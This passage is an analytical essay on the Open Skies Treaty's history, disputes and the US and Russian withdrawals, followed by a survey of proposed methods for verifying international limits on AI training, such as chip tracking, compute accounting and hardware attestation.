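The limit meant Russia could be sure that much of Kaliningrad would stay out of view on any one flight. With a camera that photographs a strip 17 kilometres wide, 500 kilometres of flying covers at most 8,500 square kilometres, a little over half of the region, though the observers could still choose which part.

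Russia's complaint about air traffic may have been true, but it was a weak defence. The treaty gives observation flights priority over ordinary traffic, so its negotiators expected some disruption and accepted it. Russia could have asked the Consultative Commission for a special rule instead of imposing its own.

### The Georgian border

The treaty forbids flights within 10 kilometres of the border with a country that is not a party. After its war with Georgia in August 2008, Russia recognised two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. It then argued that because neither was a party, crews flying over southern Russia had to stay 10 kilometres from their borders. In May 2010 it rejected an American and Romanian flight plan on these grounds. Almost all other governments regard both regions as part of Georgia, which is a party, so in their view the rule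 did not apply.

The strip of land had little military importance, but neither side could easily give way. Russia would have treated Abkhazia as part of Georgia by allowing the flight, and the other parties would have treated it as a state by accepting the refusal.

Russia and Georgia had once cooperated under the treaty. Russia flew over Georgia once a year from 2004 to 2011, sharing the aircraft with Britain, and Georgia took part in a flight over Russia that ended about a week before the 2008 war. But in April 2012 Georgia announced that it would accept no more flights with Russians on board. Spitzer points out that the treaty does not allow a party to suspend its obligations towards a single other party, so Georgia had broken the rules in response to what it saw as a Russian breach.

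This quarrel stopped the flights in January 2018. The Congressional Research Service blames the interruption on American objections to a new Russian digital camera, but those did not come to a head until September. The flights resumed in 2019 because Russia did not ask for one over Georgia.

### Retaliation and deadlock

The United States concluded in 2016 that Russia was not meeting its obligations. From the start of 2018 it shortened Russian flights over Hawaii and closed two air bases to Russian crews. Bell and Wier add that it restricted flights over the missile interceptors in Alaska. The United States aimed to push Russia into compliance, but the immediate result was that both countries were less open.

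Russia and the United States more easily settled their disputes about minimum flight heights over Chechnya and about flights during major public events. Spitzer's account suggests that by late 2018 Russia had also lifted the restriction near Abkhazia, though no crew had yet tested this. But in September 2019 Russia refused an American and Canadian flight over a military exercise in central Russia. This refusal bore more directly on the treaty's main purpose than the other disputes did, because an exercise can conceal preparations for an attack.

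Parties other than Russia also caused trouble. In 2016 Turkey kept a Russian crew away from its border with Syria. The consensus rule also gave governments a way to pursue unrelated quarrels. Turkey had vetoed Cyprus's application to join, and the Consultative Commission could take no decisions from January 2011 to July 2012 because Greece wanted the application listed on every agenda and Turkey did not.

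### Had satellites made the flights redundant?

American critics argued that the United States could get equal or better pictures from its own satellites, and that its allies could rely on American intelligence or buy commercial images. The argument about allies grew stronger as commercial satellites improved. In 2004, Dunay and colleagues wrote that the best commercial satellites had a resolution of 60 centimetres, twice as coarse as the treaty's cameras. By 2018, according to Spitzer, the best had reached 30 centimetres, matching the treaty's cameras.

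Some American officials also thought Russia gained too much from the treaty. In 2016 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency suggested that Russia might use computer processing to get more out of its new digital images than the treaty was meant to allow. Bell and Wier answer that Russia could process commercial satellite images in the same way, so it was inconsistent for critics to call commercial images a good substitute for the treaty's images while treating the treaty's images as a danger.

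Most parties, however, had no satellites. Former Secretary of State George Shultz, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, called the treaty "their only means of alleviating security concerns through timely overhead imagery". Dunay had argued in 2002 that borrowed or purchased images were a poor replacement. An ally may stop sharing, and commercial companies had regularly stopped supplying pictures of conflict zones when certain governments asked them to. A small state with its own right to fly depended only on the goodwill of the host, which had a legal duty to let it in.

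Bell and Wier recall that faulty American claims about Iraqi weapons had made foreign governments wary of American intelligence. Images that both the observer and the host had certified were more convincing than American satellite photographs.

The critics were right that the United States learned little from the flights that it could not find out for itself. Their argument was less persuasive for other countries, although better commercial pictures had made the flights less useful to them too. Washington benefited largely indirectly, through allies who could see for themselves, but it bore the costs directly. The two American observation aircraft dated from the 1960s, and in 2017 the United States could not complete about a third of its planned missions over Russia. In 2018 Congress set aside nearly $150 million to replace the aircraft.

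### The American withdrawal

President Donald Trump's administration gave notice on 22 May 2020 that the United States would leave the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 November. Janes reports that the administration cited repeated violations by Russia, including its closure of a strip of airspace beside Abkhazia and South Ossetia.

Russia did violate the treaty, but the American withdrawal was out of proportion to the violations. Most of Russia was still open to American crews, and the withdrawal closed all of it to them. Bell and Wier had argued more than a year earlier that the Russian restrictions did not fundamentally undermine what the United States and its allies gained from the treaty. They were defending the treaty, but the number of flights supports their argument.

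The withdrawal may also have broken American law. In *U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* (Krepon, 2020), the lawyer David Koplow writes that Congress had passed an act requiring 120 days' warning before the government gave notice. The administration did not comply. No American court had ever ruled on whether a president could leave a treaty despite such an act, and Koplow thought the outcome would be hard to predict.

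### Russia follows

Russia spent the next few months demanding guarantees from the remaining parties. Graef describes this sequence of events in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November 2020 | Foreign minister Sergey Lavrov asks for written promises that the others will not pass images of Russia to Washington or close the areas around American bases in their countries |
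| 11 December | Russia puts a draft decision to the Consultative Commission, for discussion on 25 January |
| 22 December | Russia demands binding acceptance before 1 January |
| 30 December | Sixteen European governments refuse, but offer to keep talking |
| 15 January 2021 | Russia announces that it will begin to withdraw |
| 27 May | President Joe Biden's administration tells Russia that the United States will not return |
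| 7 June | President Vladimir Putin signs the withdrawal law |
| 18 December | Russia's withdrawal takes effect |

Russia had a reasonable complaint. It could no longer photograph the United States, but America's allies could still photograph Russia, and Russia had no way to check whether they passed the pictures on. In 1990 the Soviet delegation had wanted every member to receive every image, but thirty years later Russia feared that the images would reach the United States, which had left the treaty.

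Still, the way Russia pursued the guarantees suggests that they were not its main concern. It set a deadline more than three weeks before the Commission was due to discuss its own draft. Russian officials also kept hinting until the following summer that Russia would stay in the treaty if the United States came back.

Biden had called Trump's decision "short-sighted" during his campaign, according to *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty* (Isachenkov, 2021). But rejoining would normally require a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and once he was in office, his State Department told allies that returning while Russia was still violating the treaty would send the "wrong message". The US Air Force had already decided to retire its two observation aircraft.

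### The parties that remain

The treaty is still in force. According to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*, it has 32 parties, including Belarus and Ukraine, and the Commission meets every month in Vienna.

They also still fly. Bosnia's defence ministry announced at least three observation flights over the country in 2026. Avaz's *Najavljen promatrački let nad Bosnom i Hercegovinom po Ugovoru „Otvoreno nebo“* (2026) reported that a German crew was due in May with observers from Croatia, France, the Czech Republic and Hungary. RTV SLON's *Ministarstvo odbrane BiH najavilo nadzorni let od 15. do 19. juna* (2026) reported plans for a flight in a Turkish aircraft in June, and its *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH* (2026) announced a Romanian flight for September.

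But the crews have few countries left to fly over. Almost a third of all flights used to cross Russia or Belarus, and Canada made more than half of its flights there. Finland and Sweden have since joined NATO, so 28 of the 32 parties now belong to an alliance whose members do not inspect one another. The other four are Belarus, Bosnia, Georgia and Ukraine. Belarus had relied on Russian aircraft and did not plan to make or accept any flights in 2022, and Russia's full-scale invasion that February made Ukraine too dangerous for unarmed observers.

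Graef, quoted in Arms Control Today, said in 2021 that the treaty "loses its rationale" without Russia. The flights over Bosnia keep crews in practice and the procedures in use, which would help if Russia ever returned, but they are unlikely to ease any serious fear of attack. Germany planned to send an Airbus A319 there in May 2026. Its parliament had approved the money for the aircraft, which has enough range for flights over Siberia, in 2015.

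## How much of the 1992 treaty came from the 1955 proposal

Bush revived the Open Skies proposal almost 34 years after Eisenhower made it, and ministers signed the treaty 34 months after Bush's speech. That speed may suggest that the earlier work was ready to use, but how far this is true depends on how much of the treaty already existed in 1955.

Eisenhower's speech was short, but the outline plan that American diplomats gave the UN disarmament subcommittee that August went further. *Open Skies: The 1955 Proposal and its Current Revival* (Boulden, 1990) describes its terms. Each country would use its own aircraft, carry a representative of the host country on every flight and fly as often as it liked. The two governments would exchange blueprints showing the strength, command structure and position of every major unit, and the location of every military plant. They would hand over similar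 information at the same time, so that neither gained an advantage, and observers on the ground would check it immediately.

| Feature | American plan, summer 1955 | Treaty, 1992 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | The United States and the Soviet Union | Members of NATO and states of the former Soviet bloc | Allies new |
| Purpose | Warning of surprise attack; a start on inspected disarmament | Openness, help in checking other agreements, crisis prevention | Partly kept |
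| Blueprints | Full exchange, checked on the ground | None | Dropped |
| Aircraft | The observers' | The host's, if it wishes | Taxi option new |
| Host's people on board | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Number of flights | Unlimited | Annual quotas | Quotas new |
| Sensors | Cameras, with no agreed limits | Four types, each with a resolution limit | Cameras kept, limits new |
| Territory | All of both countries | All of every party's land | Kept and extended |
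| Images | The observing country keeps them | The host gets a copy and any party can buy one | Sharing new |
| Link to disarmament | A first step, with no limits on weapons | A separate treaty, with no limits on weapons | Mostly kept |

The treaty kept the central idea of the 1955 proposal, that states would let one another photograph their whole territory from the air. Most of the rules it added protect the country being photographed. Under the 1955 proposal, the Soviet Union could have put a man on the aircraft flying over its territory, but it would have had little other protection.

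The 1955 plan was also much more ambitious than the treaty. Stassen estimated that a complete photographic survey of either country would take six months. Walter Levison of Boston University estimated that it would produce 225,000 photographs, which 50 interpreters could examine in 30 days at a rate of 150 each per day. Treaty flights photograph only samples of the territory. If each of the 42 flights allowed per year over Russia and Belarus covered 5,000 kilometres without overlap, using a camera that photographs a strip 17 kilometres wide, they would record about a fifth of the two countries.

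Historians disagree about when the purpose of Open Skies changed. Dunay thinks Bush moved it from verification to confidence-building when he separated it from the other arms control talks. Boulden sees a similar change in February 1957, when the United States began to offer the flights mainly as protection against surprise attack rather than as preparation for a disarmament agreement. The change was never complete, and Dunay finds it "somewhat astonishing" that the treaty's resolution limits still suit the older task of identifying large weapons.

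### Did the old proposal save time?

If a standing proposal made quick action possible, officials in 1989 should have been able to take terms from the old papers and should have finished sooner than negotiators who started from scratch.

Bell and Wier exaggerate a little when they call the plan "long-forgotten" by 1989, because some people did remember it. Canada had been the first country to endorse it officially, in October 1955. In 1958 its prime minister, John Diefenbaker, wrote to Khrushchev offering to open all or part of Canada to inspection if the Soviet Union did the same, and he repeated the offer after the U-2 affair of 1960. Canadian officials were also among those who pressed the idea on Bush.

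The terms NATO adopted in December 1989 are also closer to the August 1955 plan than the treaty is. Under both the plan and the NATO terms, observers would bring their own aircraft, take host monitors with them, fly over the whole country and keep the pictures on their own side.

Two features of the treaty that look new beside Eisenhower's offer, the taxi option and the sharing of images, resemble a Soviet proposal from 1958. At a ten-country technical conference on preventing surprise attack that November and December, Soviet delegates proposed that each country's own teams photograph its territory with foreign representatives on board, and that a joint centre process and interpret the film. In 1990 the Soviet Union again asked for flights to use the host country's aircraft and for a common centre.

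This continuity probably arose because similar interests led negotiators in 1990 to the same positions again, rather than because they inherited those positions. A government with better cameras will want to use its own aircraft, and one with more to hide will want to control the aircraft, whether or not its negotiators have read the papers of the 1950s. None of the histories describes a delegate in 1990 working from those papers.

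Some of those papers would have been little help anyway. Boulden, drawing mainly on a White House fact sheet of September 1957, describes plans to search visiting aircraft for hidden bombs with radiation detectors, and to let armed fighters escort the aircraft and force them to land if they left their route. By 1990 host countries were worried about hidden sensors, which radiation detectors cannot find.

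The 1955 proposal does not seem to have saved negotiators much time either. Open Skies took 34 months from Bush's speech to signature. The CFE Treaty, a much larger agreement covering tens of thousands of weapons, was ready for signature 20 months after negotiations began in March 1989. Governments gave the CFE Treaty priority, which accounts for some of the difference.

The proposal's history even did some harm. Four days after Bush spoke, a commentary in the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* dismissed his ideas as "offers from the past". Dunay describes the dispute over whose aircraft to use as "historically burdened" because of the American spy flights of the 1950s. He thinks the question mattered less than the negotiators believed, since the host would inspect the aircraft thoroughly before each flight.

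### Did political change do the work?

If this explanation is right, progress should have followed changes in leaders and policies, and technical work without such changes should have led nowhere. The surprise attack conference of 1958 fits this well. Boulden judges that it made considerably more progress on the substance than the UN subcommittee had, but the delegates suspended it after less than six weeks and never met again. Soviet policy changed in 1986, after Gorbachev came to power, and again in 1991, after the failed coup.

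Peter Jones, whom his publisher describes as deeply involved in the negotiations from 1989 to 1995, supports this explanation in his history of the treaty. According to John Meiter's account of the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, the treaty succeeded because political leaders directed it, while most government agencies had neither the will nor the power to negotiate it. Shrabana Barua (2016), in a review for the *Journal of Defence Studies*, reports that Jones found similar motives behind the American offers of 1955 and 1989. In both cases, the president imposed the idea on a reluctant bureaucracy.

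If American motives were much the same both times, the different outcome must have been due largely to the Soviets. In *Peter Jones's "Open Skies"*, a short article about his book, Jones (2014) writes that the Soviet leaders refused in 1955 largely because they feared exposing their weakness. By the autumn of 1991 Soviet weakness was obvious to everyone, so photographs would reveal much less.

Negotiators had most of the possible answers, including the taxi option, well before the coup, so it is only half true that they invented the details after politics had changed. Political change also slowed the work. Nearly 16 of the 34 months passed between the end of the Budapest round and the exploratory talks in Vienna, and for much of that time German unification and the CFE Treaty kept the diplomats busy.

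The negotiators left some details until after they had signed. Barua reports that Jones counts this as a drawback, though he accepts that a deadline can get a treaty finished when talks might otherwise drag on. He attributes the speed partly to the symbolic importance of signing on time and partly to ignorance of the procedures. Governments did not seriously try to consult the people who would operate the flights until after the signing, which fits the idea that leaders cared more about getting a treaty than about having a working system.

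### Did the useful preparation come from elsewhere?

Some of the treaty's rules have precedents in other arms control negotiations. Dunay and colleagues trace the timetable of a flight to the CFE Treaty. The sequence of notice, reply, arrival and inspection follows procedures that the CFE negotiators had developed for inspectors on the ground. The passive quota had a precedent in the Stockholm Document of 1986, and the 30-centimetre limit may have had one in the earlier Vienna talks.

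The treaty's rules on dangerous airspace came from civil aviation. The Soviet Union had wanted a minimum height of 10,000 metres over power stations and cities, which would have been too high for many cameras to be of much use. The negotiators instead adopted the existing safety rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body for air travel. This meant they did not have to agree on a new list of hazards, and a host country could not make up its own.

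Borrowing is a better explanation than the other two for much of the routine of a flight. Nobody in 1955 had written a timetable that the negotiators could use, and a friendlier government in Moscow would not have produced one by itself.

However, most of what the negotiators borrowed was recent. The Stockholm Document was less than three years old when Bush spoke, and governments were still writing the CFE Treaty's inspection rules while they argued about Open Skies. This preparation was useful, but nobody had done it decades ahead and kept it ready.

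Borrowing from earlier agreements also helped least with the hardest questions. Neither the Stockholm Document nor the CFE Treaty had settled whose aircraft to use. No earlier agreement limited the sharpness of an aerial camera or gave every member a right to buy the pictures. Dunay and colleagues call this right one of the most innovative features of the Open Skies treaty. The delegations had to settle these matters themselves, which took two years.

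### If Eisenhower had never made the offer

Governments would probably have accepted some aerial inspection in Europe without Eisenhower's proposal. They had already agreed to some at Stockholm, and the Warsaw Pact was offering more before Bush spoke.

Such inspection would probably have stopped at the Urals and left out North America, as the Stockholm Document and the CFE Treaty did. Dunay and colleagues point out that Open Skies was the first regional arms control agreement to cover the American mainland, Canada and Siberia. This wide coverage is the treaty's clearest inheritance from the 1955 proposal. It also made the final bargain easier, because a treaty confined to Europe could not have offered Soviet strategists flights over America.

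A separate treaty might never have come about. Dunay notes that when governments revised the CFE Treaty in 1999, they dropped any specific mention of the aerial inspections it had promised. He takes this as an indirect admission that they would not try again, and would use Open Skies aircraft if they wanted to inspect from the air. Without Open Skies, they would have had more reason to keep the promise, but they would still have had to resolve the questions they had failed to settle in 1990.

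Someone other than Eisenhower could have thought of mutual overflights. His 1955 proposal used an idea that Max Millikan of MIT had brought to the Quantico panel after hearing people discuss it at an arms control meeting in Cambridge. In 1989 Mulroney thought Gorbachev might propose overflights, although Gorbachev too would have been borrowing the idea from Eisenhower.

Without the 1955 proposal, it would have been harder to find a president willing to adopt the idea. Bush's advisers were looking for an American initiative, and a Republican president had already proposed this one. Scowcroft's objection about satellites might have defeated a Canadian suggestion with no such history. A treaty covering the territory from Vancouver to Vladivostok would probably have come later, if at all. The rules for each flight would have been much the same, because the negotiators took so few of them from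 the 1950s.

### The proposals that never came back

Even if the 1955 proposal did help in this way, one success cannot show that early proposals usually help. People study Open Skies because it came back, and they have less reason to study the ideas that did not. These are some of them:

- At Geneva in 1955, France proposed that governments cut their military budgets and put the savings into a fund for international development.
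- In 1956, the United States proposed a trial inspection area of 20,000 to 30,000 square miles, containing a naval installation, an air force unit and an army combat unit but nothing sensitive.
- In 1978, France proposed a system of aerial or satellite surveillance for Europe.

A list of failures would also not settle whether early proposals help. Suppose diplomats shelved 40 inspection schemes during the Cold War and four later became treaties. If only one in 50 schemes with no earlier proposal became a treaty, an early proposal would look valuable, even though only one in ten of the shelved schemes succeeded. But diplomats might have thought of the best ideas first, and those ideas might have succeeded anyway.

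It is also hard to decide what counts as the return of a proposal. Governments accepted inspections of forces in Europe in 1986 and 1990, but presented neither agreement as a revival of the joint inspection that Eden had proposed at Geneva. A historian who counted only proposals revived under their original names would include Eisenhower's but miss Eden's.

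## Preparing AI verification before governments negotiate

By the end of 2025, researchers had worked out AI verification in much more detail than Eisenhower's advisers had worked out aerial inspection by July 1955. No government had given them an agreement to verify, so Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted one under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and check compliance by tracking AI chips.

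Companies build AI models by training them, and the largest training runs use thousands of specialised chips for months. Most proposals for AI verification start with these chips because they fill large buildings, consume a lot of electricity and come from a small number of factories, whereas a finished model fits on a few disks and is easy to copy.

### Counting chips and visiting data centres

The simplest method is on-site inspection. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, asked how the American and Chinese governments could check on each other, assuming that both wanted an agreement and that either might use its full resources to cheat. Inspectors would visit each data centre, count its chips and install security cameras so that nobody could remove any unnoticed. Inspections could begin immediately, because they require access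 but no new technology.

A chip count covers only the sites inspectors know about. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. A cheat would not need a conspicuous site, because several modest data centres can share one large training run. Inspectors would first locate the existing chips, then monitor the factories and watch for smuggling. They might have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips.

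*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent "layers" of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Governments could set these up with relatively little preparation. It is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are to the people committing it.

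### Records of computing use

Inspectors who know where the chips are still need to find out what they are doing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. Researchers have proposed *compute accounting*, in which each data centre would keep a register of everything its chips do, inspectors would check the register, and the operator would show that the hours left unexplained are too few for a violation.

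Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A forbidden training run would need 2 million. If inspectors can confirm 95 per cent of the chip-hours in the centre's register, 360,000 remain unexplained, too few for the run. But six such data centres would have 2.16 million unexplained chip-hours in total, which would be enough if they worked together. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the unexplained hours across the whole country.

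Checking the register is the hard part. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether they get the same result. They would need the operator's code and data, so they would have to work in a data centre that both governments trusted to keep secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A dishonest operator might also write code designed to pass the test, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such code among the unsolved problems. Power meters could show roughly how hard the chips are working, but a determined government could probably disguise the pattern.

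A cruder method limits how fast groups of chips can communicate, so nobody has to read the register. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while a question and its answer take up very little. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but give them only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with small changes to existing equipment.

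### Chips that report on themselves

The most ambitious methods use *attestation*, in which the hardware produces evidence that a distant inspector can check. For example, a chip could prove roughly where it is. A server in a known place sends it a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. But anyone who extracted the key could put it in another device and move the real chip wherever they liked. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on this.

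Baker and colleagues would also use security features inside the chips to record what each chip has run. Some are already common because they help keep out hackers. These features could eventually leave inspectors with less doubt than any other method. However, each government would have to be sure the supplier had not built in a back door, and might have to replace chips that were too easy to tamper with.

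Engineers could instead attach a separate device to existing chips. A network tap would intercept the data passing between chips so inspectors could compare it with the declared work. Another design puts a secure processor beside the chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

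| Method | What it would show | What the two reports say about readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, site visits and cameras | Where the declared chips are | Usable now, given access |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of violation | Nearly ready, but of uncertain effect |
| Slow outside connections | That a group of chips is not part of a larger training run | Small changes to existing equipment |
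| Compute accounting | Whether the declared work explains the chips' time | Needs trusted data centres and ways to detect faked work |
| Location reports from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Needs better protection for the key |
| Network taps | What a group of chips has run | Needs new devices and new methods of analysis |
| Security features in chips | What each chip has run | Some exist, but a state could probably defeat them |

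Governments would also have to test a model to learn whether it is dangerous, which none of these methods shows. They could use secure hardware that runs only tests both sides have approved and keeps the model secret, but Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing AI models is still at an early stage.

They found that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. They were still hopeful, because inspectors with more access can often do without the missing technology. But Soviet leaders refused that kind of access for thirty years, so governments may find access harder to provide than the technology.

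### What governments had agreed by November 2026

The nuclear agreements that many AI researchers use as a model were in poor condition by 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February without a successor. A conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty then ended without consensus. But concern about AI had created some momentum for cooperation.

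The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Automated AI research, the use of AI systems to develop better ones, could make progress much faster.

On 25 September, after President Trump received President Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was to meet by November. The Chinese government confirmed both steps the next day but called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements and explains that Trump dislikes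 the term AI. Both governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits. These are confidence-building measures, in the language of older arms control talks. They do not limit either country's AI, so there is nothing yet to verify.

Earlier that month, two scholars had proposed something similar. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes recommendations by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who had taken part in an unofficial dialogue that began in 2019. Jiang wanted a military hotline for AI incidents, a ban on letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". The incident channel resembles his hotline, so the unofficial talks may have contributed to it. But neither government had endorsed the recommendations, and two nuclear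 powers could easily have thought of a hotline on their own.

On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen the following week. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That would give experts something practical to discuss, though it falls far short of admitting inspectors to data centres. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted the United States to keep its lead.

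### What to prepare first

Researchers disagree about how to use the time before governments want an agreement. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, nuclear weapons specialists Panda and McKeon (2026) urge the AI community to prepare technical work now, "even if the political opportunity seems unlikely". They do not expect this work to produce an agreement by itself. In their reading of nuclear history, the main obstacles to strong verification were political, both at home and abroad.

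Center for Humane Technology's *We need AI treaties* gives the opposite account to Panda and McKeon's, arguing that nuclear agreements happened largely because of technology, since rivals could not trust each other's promises until they had ways to check them. The test ban talks of 1963 fit Panda and McKeon's version better. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year while Washington wanted seven. The technical problem was real, because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. But each government based its number on how much doubt it would accept, not on a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

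The history of Open Skies also supports Panda and McKeon's argument about the politics. Of the three explanations for the 1992 treaty, political change best accounts for when governments signed it, even though much of its text came from borrowed procedures.

*The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, an essay of September 2026, accepts the need to prepare but argues for postponing much of the technical work. It describes an American president who suddenly becomes alarmed about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than all of humanity. He would have no time for a treaty like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took three years to negotiate and two more to bring into effect. The essay predicts that he would have closer to the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis.

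In this scenario, officials spend two to four weeks putting together an interim deal with China that gives them about three months. They check compliance with methods they already trust, such as spies, satellites and inspectors, while using the time and a very large budget to build the tools for a lasting agreement. The essay estimates that fewer than 100 people now work seriously on monitoring and verifying advanced AI, and suggests a crisis could multiply that number by a hundred or a thousand. Elaborate devices can therefore wait, and for now the essay recommends preparing inspection procedures, ways to account for the chip supply, satellite monitoring and a memo for the president.

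The case for starting the elaborate work sooner is that money cannot shorten every delay. Scher and Thiergart name several projects that must begin early, including secure processors, trusted data centres and tracking existing chips. They estimate that one secure processor would take just under two years, about eight times as long as the interim deal would last. Tracking gets harder with delay, because each month of unrecorded sales leaves inspectors more chips to find. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* says that without preparation now, its preferred way of pacing AI research "will be impossible to implement".

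*The Scramble* has a good answer for the most complicated devices. A president in a crisis would not stake national security on equipment that his own experts had never seen, and engineers might spend years perfecting a device for an agreement that governments never want. But the argument is weaker for projects that are slow and fairly certain to be useful, such as a register of chips. The essay includes chip accounting in the work to do now, so the two sides disagree less than they first appear to.

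*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) suggests a middle course in which governments first build an incomplete verification system, with gaps they could close quickly once they had the political will.

Diplomats left details for later several times in the history of Open Skies, with mixed results. The vague wording on aircraft agreed at Stockholm left a dispute that held up the later talks, and governments never settled the terms of the CFE Treaty's aerial inspections. But the Consultative Commission, which had a limit to work from and a clear question to answer, soon found a way to test cameras. An interim AI deal would probably have a better chance of becoming a lasting one if it specified who had to finish it and which questions they had to settle.

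### Who would reveal more

Aerial inspection in 1955 would have exposed far more Soviet secrets than American ones. To see what AI inspection might reveal, Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size. Inspectors might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The same information would also show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, which sites do national security work and how a leading company organises its training. Coe and Vaynman described this problem for arms control in general.

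Daley thinks the fear of spying can reinforce itself. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which require more access and so increase the fear of spying. Better AI makes this worse in one respect, because the software that detects a forbidden training run can also extract other secrets from the same data. An inspected government has to worry about what future software will find in the data it hands over today.

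Cryptographers may be able to break this loop. An article in Lawfare explains that one government could run an agreed program on its private data and give the other only the result, with proof that it used the right program and data. Daley accepts that, under stated assumptions, such methods can limit what a message reveals. He mentions recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says it is still conjecture that a whole inspection system could do the same against a hostile state.

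He would require every monitoring system to have what he calls *filterability*, meaning that the inspected side can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The Treaty on Open Skies partly provided this by giving the host a copy of every photograph, so the host could judge what the observers had learned. A Chinese or American official could keep a copy of a year's chip records just as easily, but would find it much harder to predict what a later AI system might infer from them.

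The imbalance between the United States and China would also differ from the one in 1955. *The Scramble* puts China about six months behind the United States, which suggests that American companies have more methods worth copying. Chinese officials may worry more about revealing how many advanced chips China has and which ones its army uses. If each side is protecting something different, a bargain may be easier to reach than it was for Eisenhower and Khrushchev. Baker and Shevardnadze later reached one over aircraft and closed areas.

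### What a government can see without permission

American satellites reduced Washington's need for Soviet consent to overflights, and may later have made it easier for Moscow to consent. Satellites can also find large data centres and their power supplies, and intelligence agencies can follow chip sales. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their six layers of verification, because a photograph of a building does not show what the chips inside are doing. Daley cites a comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe between missile silos, which satellites could count, and biological weapons. A silo is easy to recognise and has few other uses, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon. A data centre is as visible as a silo, but its uses are as varied as a fermenter's.

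Another difference, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026) in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, is that nuclear inspectors relied on physical measurements that any trained expert could repeat. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors measured the neutrons coming from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Nobody has a comparable instrument for finding out whether an AI model will do harm. Chip counts and power readings are physical measurements, however, so governments can verify a limit on computing power more easily than a limit on what a model can do.

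Outside monitoring may also have the opposite effect and make a government less willing to share its records. An inspector who photographs an airfield that a satellite has already found learns little, but with AI, outside information may make the shared records more revealing. Daley warns that someone could combine harmless-looking chip records with satellite images, power use, job advertisements and published research to work out when a company will finish its next model.

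### Joint trials

The trial flights are the part of the Open Skies story that AI researchers could most easily copy. Crews flew them for years before the treaty took effect, starting with Canada's flight over Hungary. Nuclear scientists also ran joint trials. The United States and the Soviet Union held the first of two Joint Verification Experiments, pictured in Panda and McKeon's article, at the Nevada Test Site.

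Daley's longer example is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods for detecting nuclear explosions. The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later used its ideas. He takes this as evidence that experts can test methods together before their governments agree on a treaty. Since AI researchers cannot wait twenty years, he proposes short rounds of testing that they can revise as they go. Each country could begin with its own exercises, or unofficial groups could run them. The exercises would measure what a method detects, what secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. Daley wants these trials to take place before treaty positions become fixed. NATO's position was fixed by December 1989, before any of its members had made a trial flight.

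Trials with willing hosts can mislead, however. Hungary wanted the Canadian flight to succeed, and an AI company that volunteers its data centre will want its trial to succeed too. Such a trial could show how long it takes to count 10,000 chips and whether the cameras get in the way. Testing whether a method catches cheating requires someone to try to cheat. Baker and colleagues therefore ask for both pilot programmes and red teaming, in which experts look for ways to defeat a method. Daley proposes that a trusted panel keep the details secret, so that the tests do not teach others how to evade verification.

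IFP recommends using the official US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described could be a start. Both governments would learn more about inspection by jointly counting the chips at one American and one Chinese data centre, which would require little new technology.

### How long methods stay useful

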